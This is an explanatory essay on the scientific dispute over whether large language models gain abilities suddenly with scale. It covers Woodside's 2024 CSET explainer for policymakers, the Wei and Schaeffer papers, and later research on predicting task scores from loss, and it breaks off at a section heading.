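# CSET's 2024 Explainer on Emergent Abilities in Language Models: Presenting a Scientific Dispute to Policymakers

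## The 2022 claim of sudden abilities and the 2023 critique

Thomas Woodside wrote *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a short explainer for policymakers, in April 2024 as a junior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It addresses whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gain abilities suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. Journalists, researchers and members of Congress had been discussing "emergent" capabilities without agreeing on what the word meant, and two prominent papers seemed to give opposite answers. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, reported that many abilities appear suddenly. In 2023 three Stanford researchers replied that many of those jumps came from how people had scored the models. The dispute concerned models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which newer models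 have since overtaken.

The word "emergence" causes part of the confusion. In the study of complex systems, it means behaviour of a whole that is hard to work out from its parts, as with an ant colony. Everything a language model learns is emergent in that sense, and nobody in this dispute denies it. The disagreement is about a narrower kind of emergent ability, one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that appeared suddenly and surprised people.

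### Tokens, loss and metrics

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, such as word fragments or digits. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. Researchers average this over a large body of text. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale, and lower is better for both.

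Scale means the size of a model and of its training. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to scale. The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls as a power law. Given enough data, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Later work has replaced the exact figures but still finds a smooth curve.

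Users, however, care whether the model can add two numbers or answer a question about history, not what its loss is. To measure that, a researcher needs a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and a metric (a rule that turns the model's answers into a score). An all-or-nothing metric such as exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer, while a partial-credit metric gives higher scores as answers get closer to correct.

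Loss and task scores can behave differently. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares them for the models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got it right 8 percent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. Ganguli and colleagues liken this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than conditions on a particular day. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text used to calculate average loss, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

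### What Wei and colleagues reported

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its name and its standard definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. They describe a graph of performance against scale in which scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then climb well above it. Nobody could extrapolate the rise from the flat part of the curve alone.

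The paper surveys existing results, mostly from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model must solve a new one without further training. One of its main examples is an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced benchmark of over 200 tasks. The task covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's performance stays near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumps at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). The performance of LaMDA, a Google model family, follows the same pattern, with the jump at about 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters).

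Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model grasps the sense of a word in its sentence, is better evidence of unpredictability. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes (around 5 × 10^23 FLOPs). GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the problem and suggested training a model of a different design. Google's PaLM then beat chance without the redesign, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, so even GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from its flat results.

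Wei and colleagues make clear that the scale at which an ability emerges can vary. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A statement such as "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" therefore applies only to one model family at one time.

The authors also raised the explanation that their critics would later develop. They wrote that scoring by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". To check, they plotted the loss on the correct answers next to the usual score for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumps. For all six, the loss was already improving among models of 27 billion parameters or fewer, so these models were getting better at the tasks even though their scores were still close to chance.

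Wei and colleagues gave three reasons why the lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps. On the three tasks in which the model writes out an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the score jumped. On three such generative tasks, the jump remained under metrics that give some credit for overlap with the reference answer, such as BLEU and ROUGE. Scores also jump on many classification tasks, although a multiple-choice answer has no intermediate steps to get partly right.

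The argument from classification is weaker than it looks, because multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. A model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 if it does not. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The classification tasks show that long answers are not the only source of jumps, but the scoring could still be causing them. The elbow in the loss is harder to dismiss, since loss has no threshold.

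### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the metric explanation into a small mathematical model. It starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so that probability, p, follows directly:

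p = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α).

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the task is to produce an answer L tokens long, and that the researcher gives a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L.

The researcher could instead score the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected distance is about

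token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

This is a straight line in p, while p^L is a steep curve. The values for a five-token answer are as follows.

| Probability of getting each token right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Token edit distance, 5(1 − p) | Expected correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00032 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 59 |
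| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 |

The model improves a great deal between p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, but exact match barely rises. Between 0.5 and 0.9, a slightly larger step, exact match rises from 3 percent to 59 percent. Edit distance falls at the same rate across the whole range.

A small test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A test with 100 questions cannot record any score between 0 and 1 percent. A model with p = 0.2 has a true accuracy of 0.032 percent, so it will score exactly zero on such a test about 97 times in 100, and a researcher would need some 3,000 questions to expect even one correct answer. On the published graph, the model would then appear unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. They add that developers train few very large models, so the steep part of the curve has hardly any points.

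The computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates the same effect in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) with an athlete who jumps a little higher each week of training. If the coach records only whether the athlete clears a one-metre hurdle, the record shows weeks of failure and then sudden success.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. When a model adds numbers, for example, a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong. They also treat the error rate as the same for every token, which it is not, and in an appendix they introduce one of their steps as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". The failure of independence affects how sharp the curve should be. If a model's mistakes come in clusters, fully correct answers are more common than p^L. In the extreme case where the tokens are either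 all right or all wrong, accuracy is simply p and the metric adds no sharpness. The formula shows how a jump could arise, but Schaeffer and colleagues defend it only by pointing out that its curves resemble the published ones. Experiments are needed to test whether it describes real models.

### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 because outsiders could query it. They tested four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models' accuracy was above chance and fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L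 predicts.

This is good evidence that "cannot do it at all" was the wrong description of the small models, but weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with size. The data include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they omit the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues placed GPT-3's jump. A line through four points with a gap that large could miss a sudden change. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also object that the graph with the extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look like part of a steady climb. They add that the formula was matched to the data by eye, with no error bounds or statistical test.

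The next test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench. If abilities really appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric, but if the choice of metric produces them, they should cluster under a few. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an "emergence score" for combinations of task, metric and model family, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In a list of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities fell under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That share depends partly on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

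The follow-up avoids that difficulty by holding the task and the model fixed. The researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's score jumps under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the right answer. But the check covers only a few tasks, and on one of them, about Swahili proverbs, Berti and colleagues see no jump under the original metric either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also objects that the Brier score depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options, so it may not track the model's ability to pick the right one.

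For the last test, the researchers tried to produce jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, a sudden "ability" to rebuild images appeared. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they scored a point only for getting every character in a set right. These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they don't show which of the jumps in language models arose that way.

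The paper also warns more broadly that a few results will look like jumps by chance, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of tasks (at least 220), metrics (about 40) and model families (about 10). The paper puts the total at about a million. Its own figures multiply to 88,000, but the warning holds for either total.

### What the critique claimed, and the replies

Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. In their limitations, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private. They also allow that a rival account, in which the scaling law itself has a break, could be true of some abilities while theirs is true of others. In their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible"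 for emergent abilities. They softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied that same May in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks that jump under exact match improve smoothly under another metric, but does not think this makes the jumps unimportant. If the question is 15 + 23, Wei argues, 37 is perhaps closer to the correct answer of 38 than −2.591 is, but neither is useful to the person asking, and any scheme for partial credit would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues later gave a sharper example. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but if each digit is a token, the edit distance is only 1, the minimum for a wrong answer.

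Wei also returned to the cases where changing the metric had not removed the jump. On a task that asks for transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and several generative tasks still rise sharply under metrics that give partial credit. The evidence from the generative tasks has since weakened somewhat, because Schaeffer and colleagues show by simulation, in the appendix to their published version, that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics. BLEU can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because it looks for matching runs of four words. This doesn't affect the kink in the loss. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, took a similar view in Quanta Magazine's February 2024 account of the dispute, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*: "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

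The most important part of Wei's reply for policy is about prediction. Wei writes that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast the score they care about. They would measure loss and accuracy on small models, extrapolate the loss to a large model, and convert that into an expected exact-match score. In May 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's losses from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half its compute. Later researchers tried to make such forecasts.

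Barak explains that the p^L formula works for addition because everyone knows what the parts of the answer are. For many real tasks, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning, nobody knows how to break the work into simple, predictable pieces before a model has done it. So although he accepts the critique's mathematics, he concludes in Windows on Theory that not all emergent abilities are a mirage.

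By the end of 2023, the two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that small models improve in ways that all-or-nothing scores hide, and neither had shown that it could predict when a useful score would rise sharply. They disagreed about which of these facts to emphasize and how many jumps would remain under a better metric.

The BIG-Bench count of 5 metrics in 39 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the cutoff for emergence. The emergence score is the gap between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, the critique counts a case as emergent only if the score exceeds 100, which they consider far too strict. They imagine four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The gap is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence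 score is 8.5, far below the cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump. The example is not ideal, since its scores double before the jump, whereas Wei and colleagues had in mind a curve that stays flat near chance at first, which makes the typical step tiny and the emergence score large. But a cutoff of 100 will still miss many curves that a reader would call sudden, and the critique might have found jumps under more than five metrics with a looser one. The 92 percent figure does not depend on the cutoff, because it is based on Wei's hand-labelled list.

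## From television and Congress to the April 2024 explainer

The word "emergent" reached television shortly before the critique appeared. On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on AI at Google, transcribed in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* The correspondent Scott Pelley told viewers that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have." His example was a Google program that had adapted "on its own" to Bengali, supposedly without any training in the language. According to BuzzFeed News, Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google's own paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026 percent of the training data.

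Wei and colleagues wrote nothing about models teaching themselves. Their definition compares smaller models with larger ones, while Pelley described a single program. They attribute a similar ability, answering questions in Persian, to PaLM's training data as well as its size. Pelley was closer to the paper in calling the skills unexpected, since developers do not explicitly train models on these tasks.

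Three weeks later, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) went to the other extreme. In its article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Katharine Miller addressed the fear that a bigger model might turn out to be unpredictable and malevolent. Citing Schaeffer, she wrote that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". The article ends with Schaeffer's view that if human-level general AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that view, because Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models and made no forecasts about future ones. Two weeks after the article, they stated in a revised preprint that they were not ruling out emergent abilities.

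On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would fund outside research. The signers were the Republican chairs and senior Democrats of the full committee and two subcommittees. According to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they wanted NIST to award the money openly and on scientific merit, and they complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential". They also wrote that a finding of "emergent capabilities" had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", citing the Stanford critique. Both "debunked" and "rigorous statistical analysis" misdescribe that paper, which matched its formula to the data by eye and said that some abilities might still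 be emergent.

### Woodside and the explainer's argument

Woodside's explainer came out four months after the letter and quotes both the letter and Pelley. Woodside was then a Horizon Junior Fellow on CSET's Foundational Research Grants team, and had previously researched machine learning safety at UC Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety and done engineering work at start-ups and NASA. According to *Thomas Woodside*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists, the job at CSET was to bridge technical and policy discussions of AI, and Woodside had already co-written two published machine learning papers.

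In February 2024, Woodside also argued that Congress should write into law a requirement, then imposed by executive order, that developers of the most advanced models report safety test results to the government. Woodside later co-founded the Secure AI Project and became a lead advocate for SB 53, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to The Intelligence Horizon's *Thomas Woodside (Secure AI Project)*. The explainer's focus on dangerous surprises is consistent with that record, although it recommends only more research.

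The CSET explainer begins with the older, complex-systems meaning of emergence. Woodside's examples are ant colonies, market prices and bureaucracies, which nobody could work out by looking at a single ant, sale or official. An engineer can, however, explain a car from its parts and swap a broken part for an identical one, which would be hard to do with a bureaucracy. Programmers usually try to build software like a car, in modules with predictable effects, and tend to regard emergence as a bug, but deep learning depends on it. A language model learns from training, rather than from a programmer, that apples grow on trees, and its developers find out afterwards what else it can do.

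Woodside introduces the newer meaning, sudden jumps with scale, only after explaining the older one. Separating the two prevents a mistake that readers of the Stanford HAI article could easily make. Schaeffer says there that no evidence shows "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", the usual slogan for the older meaning, but changing the metric could not test that claim. A reader who separates the two meanings can accept the entire critique and still believe that engineers cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters.

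Woodside contrasts smooth scaling laws with progress on individual tasks, which is "more choppy", and uses three-digit addition as the example. Woodside says policymakers should care because defenders would have a harder time if models suddenly became able to find and exploit serious software flaws at a certain size than if that skill had grown predictably.

Woodside next quotes the one-sentence definition from Wei and colleagues and correctly points out that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. A footnote shows why this matters. An NBA player has basketball abilities that the same person lacked at five, but developed them through years of small improvements. Those abilities would count as emergent under the one-sentence definition, even though Wei and colleagues don't treat an accumulation of small improvements as emergence. Woodside is a little hard on them over unpredictability,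 because their introduction gives a longer definition which says that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Woodside summarises the critique plainly in terms of partial credit, and adds that all-or-nothing scores may matter more in practice, since a model that can almost do a task "is not much more useful" than one that can't do it at all. Wei had made the same point in 2023. It holds for arithmetic, where a nearly correct sum is wrong, but less well for work that a person will check and finish. A programmer can often repair code that almost runs, and an expert planning an attack might be able to complete a plan that is almost right. For misuse especially, partial success deserves more attention than Woodside gives it.

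Woodside then observes that the critics applied their alternative metrics only after other researchers had found the jumps, so their critique doesn't settle whether anyone can forecast an ability before training a larger model. For some abilities, even defining partial credit is hard. Woodside's example is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours drafting plans for biological attacks, which the researchers then scored. Woodside doubts that anyone could easily find a smooth measure for predicting when a model would make a real difference to such plans.

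Waiting until developers have trained the model helps less than one might hope. Woodside gives three reasons:

- Good tests take time to build. By Woodside's account, the biological weapons trials came almost a year after GPT-4's release.
- Users can find new ways to get more out of a finished model. In chain-of-thought prompting, they ask the model to work step by step, which can greatly improve its mathematics without further training.
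- A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If a human tester fails to get round a model's safeguards, an automated search may still succeed.

Chain-of-thought prompting links this problem to the original dispute, though Woodside doesn't mention the link. Wei and colleagues list it as an emergent ability because on maths word problems it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOPs or more. A developer who tried the technique on small models would have seen no benefit and might have dropped it. The safety of a large model can therefore depend on a technique that looked useless on smaller ones.

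Woodside also describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley. According to Woodside, forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks in 2022, then did much better the following year. But a government with a correct forecast of a benchmark score still wouldn't know how much good or harm the model would do in the world, which Woodside thinks may be harder to predict.

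The explainer closes with five takeaways. Language models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not predict. Researchers have become better at predicting abilities, but serious gaps remain. Unpredictable advances are riskier because they leave less time to respond. Finally, predicting and measuring abilities, including their real-world effects, needs much more research.

Most of this advice holds whichever side is right about the jumps. Evaluators still have to find the smooth measure before the large model exists if the critics are right, and the need for better forecasts is even more obvious if they are wrong. Woodside can therefore give policymakers something to act on without settling the technical argument. But he doesn't estimate how likely a sudden dangerous jump is, which policymakers might most want to know and which would depend on which side is right.

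Woodside keeps the main text free of equations and puts the finer points in four footnotes. One rules out "strong emergence", the philosophical idea that nobody could predict the whole from its parts even in principle. Another gives the exact definition of token edit distance, which the main text describes loosely as predicting "each individual digit". This works well because the simplified account is still roughly right, and careful readers can see what Woodside simplified.

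### Checking the explainer against its sources

Some of the explainer's slips would not affect a policymaker's view of AI. In the most surprising of these, Woodside writes that the House Science Committee had declared the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues debunked. The letter's footnote names a different work, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described their tests of an early version of GPT-4. Schaeffer and colleagues tested none of that paper's claims. Their language-model evidence came from GPT-3 and published BIG-Bench results, and the preprint cited in the letter does not list *Sparks* among its references. The six members had overstated the critique and applied it to the wrong paper. Committee staff would want to know this, but it has no bearing on whether abilities appear suddenly.

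Woodside similarly uses three-digit addition to illustrate both the original claim and the critique, but the critics' two GPT-3 tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The substitution spares the reader a second example, and the mechanism is the same, but the three-digit result is not in the Stanford paper. Woodside also writes that "perplexity changes smoothly" without defining perplexity, just after a caption that calls nearly the same thing "loss". A newcomer may not know the word but can follow the argument without it.

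More importantly, Woodside credits the critics with a forecast, writing that with the partial-credit metric they "could directly predict the sudden changes" in the all-or-nothing score. Schaeffer and colleagues reported only that their formula matched the results "qualitatively", meaning that the curves had a similar shape, and they already had the results from every model they plotted. Three paragraphs later, Woodside calls prediction in advance an unresolved question, but then repeats the overstatement in the second takeaway, writing that metrics like the critics' "have improved our ability to predict what future LLMs will be able to do". The critique gave researchers a reason to try such forecasts but did not show that they work. A policymaker who relied on that takeaway would be too confident of getting early warning of new abilities.

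Woodside also inaccurately credits the critics with devising smooth metrics. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already part of BIG-Bench, and token edit distance adapts a standard way of comparing strings of text. Researchers therefore had the tools for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions before anyone reported a jump, and could have used them sooner. The difficulty Woodside describes is real for tasks like the RAND experiment, where no obvious measure exists.

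Woodside omits an important qualification from each side. He presents the critics as claiming that emergence is "merely" a mirage and leaves out their statement that language models may still have emergent abilities. He quotes the abstract of their preprint, although they had also softened their conclusion in the NeurIPS version, published months before the explainer. From the 2022 paper, he quotes the admission that exact-match scoring may disguise gradual improvement, but not the later remark by Wei and colleagues that missing partial credit is "at best an incomplete explanation". These omissions make the critics' claim seem more sweeping than it was and the 2022 paper's concession seem larger. With both qualifications restored, a policymaker would see that the two papers are compatible, because some reported jumps came from the scoring and others may not have. The critics' caveat would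 also have been the best reply to the word "debunked", which Woodside answers only by noting that Wei and colleagues had foreseen the objection.

The explainer also omits the meta-analysis, which found that over 92 percent of the hand-labelled BIG-Bench cases fell under two metrics. Including this finding would have made the critique look broader than a point about arithmetic, but a fair summary would then have needed to explain why the percentage is hard to interpret. A short explainer could reasonably leave this out, since none of it helps anyone forecast a new ability.

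Leaving out the argument about small test sets was a worse omission, because it leads to practical advice for officials deciding which evaluations to fund. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in 200 attempts. A test of 100 attempts will produce no successes about 61 percent of the time, and an evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the ability. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of no successes falls below 1 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend large tests for this reason when researchers prefer an all-or-nothing score. Woodside tells policymakers that smooth metrics are hard to devise for complex tasks, but doesn't mention that evaluators could keep an all-or-nothing score for some of those tasks and run more trials. This would be feasible for hacking exercises that a computer can grade, though hardly for a study in which each attempt takes a team hundreds of hours.

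Woodside also doesn't discuss how much the size at which an ability appears can change. Woodside frames the scientific question as whether anyone can predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training, and mentions new training techniques and data only as complications. Wei and colleagues give an example. Researchers first found that training models to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. OpenAI's InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion, then beat much larger models in human ratings across many uses. A policymaker who reads that models could not add "until they reached a certain scale" might reasonably consider a rule that applies only above a fixed size. Such a rule could cover the first model to gain a dangerous ability but miss smaller models that gain it a year or two later.

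## What later research and later models showed about prediction

Woodside left open whether anyone can predict a model's abilities before training it. Most attempts use the method Wei described in 2023, which is to forecast a large model's loss and convert it into a score on a particular task. Scaling laws had already made the loss fairly predictable. Since early 2024, researchers have mostly worked on the conversion, and have found several reasons why it fails and a few methods that partly fix it.

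### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which appeared in March 2024, a few weeks before the explainer, challenged the mirage explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They plotted scores on 12 tests, in English and Chinese, against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval) and two sets of school maths problems (GSM8K and a Chinese translation).

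Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with partial-credit metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the threshold and then rose, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the only cause. The Brier score improved earlier, but they do not count this as clear progress because of their objection to that metric. They did not repeat the check on the maths problems, where answers can be several tokens long and the critics' p^L formula is a more natural explanation. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their models, since loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

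Scores on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start, which suggests that the multiple-choice format was not the weaker models' main problem with MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters more. RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university and professional exams.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose a different reason for the flat stretch. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. Below the threshold, these trends roughly cancelled out, so the average score barely moved. Once performance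 on the easiest questions began its second rise, both groups were improving and the average score jumped.

A model can get worse at a task before it gets better, as a question about heat shows. The question is which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer an average probability of only 18 percent, and gave 29 percent to an answer that would be right without the "not". A model that improves at physics before it improves at negation will do worse on this question.

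If the trends on easy and hard questions cancel out, a forecaster can still measure each one while the overall score is flat. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then extended both curves and averaged them. On three benchmarks, this predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. But they chose the threshold by eye from the full graph and the type of curve after seeing the pattern, and a forecaster working before the jump could do neither. Their results show that small models' answers contain information about a coming jump, but not that anyone could have used it in time.

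### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Two months after the explainer, all three Stanford critics and several new co-authors examined the conversion from loss to score in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024). They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the models' scores on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they measured the probability relative to the other options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

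Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it divides the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss would not show whether the model answers correctly. These differences do not reliably average out over a whole benchmark.

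The follow-up also weakens one of the critics' own remedies from 2023, when they used the Brier score to smooth out LaMDA's jumps. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, and using it did not restore the lost link between scores and compute. A metric can therefore produce a smooth curve without making the next point easy to predict. The explainer conflates smoothness with predictability in its second takeaway, that such metrics have improved prediction.

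In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed loss in a simple, predictable way on only 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, some scores jumped suddenly, while others got worse as loss improved, went up and down, or showed no trend. They also counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although a forecaster with enough data can sometimes extend one. The 39 percent therefore measures how often one simple method works, and a better method might work on more tasks.

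Their other finding makes it harder to use loss as a general measure of ability. Researchers comparing models trained on different text have to choose a common text on which to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. Which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

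Training data seems to explain much of this. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the choice of training text largely determines how loss on one kind of text relates to loss on another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even when developers change a model's size or architecture. That fits the results of Du and colleagues, who trained all their models on the same text. A developer who improves the data for the next model can't rely on the old relationship between loss and ability.

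### The same model, trained twice

Most graphs in the original dispute show one training run at each model size. But training starts from random numbers, so a second run with a different seed produces a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did poorly. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size.

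This can make gradual progress look sudden even if nothing is wrong with the metric. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10 percent at one size, 50 percent at the next and 90 percent at the one after. A researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see failure, then success, and report a jump. Another researcher using different random seeds might see the jump at a different size. The jump is real in both cases, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

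To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues measured each model's highest loss on any token of the answer. The two groups remained. The researchers also reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some versions scored near zero on MMLU and others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The low scorers had failed to learn the answer format, so this experiment shows less about knowledge than the benchmark's name suggests. Resetting a few layers is also a much smaller change than training a new model.

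In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs of Pythia, a family of open research models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned it sooner on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

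The researchers traced these jumps to attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they transferred the new attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the missing ability. This is strong evidence that the model had changed abruptly inside. But the tasks were simple, and GPT-3 is more than 400 times the size of the largest model they studied. Nobody can afford to train a leading model dozens of times, so it is unclear how much luck matters at that scale. If it matters a lot, even an excellent forecaster could give only the probability that a planned model will have an ability.

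### Forecasting from models that fail

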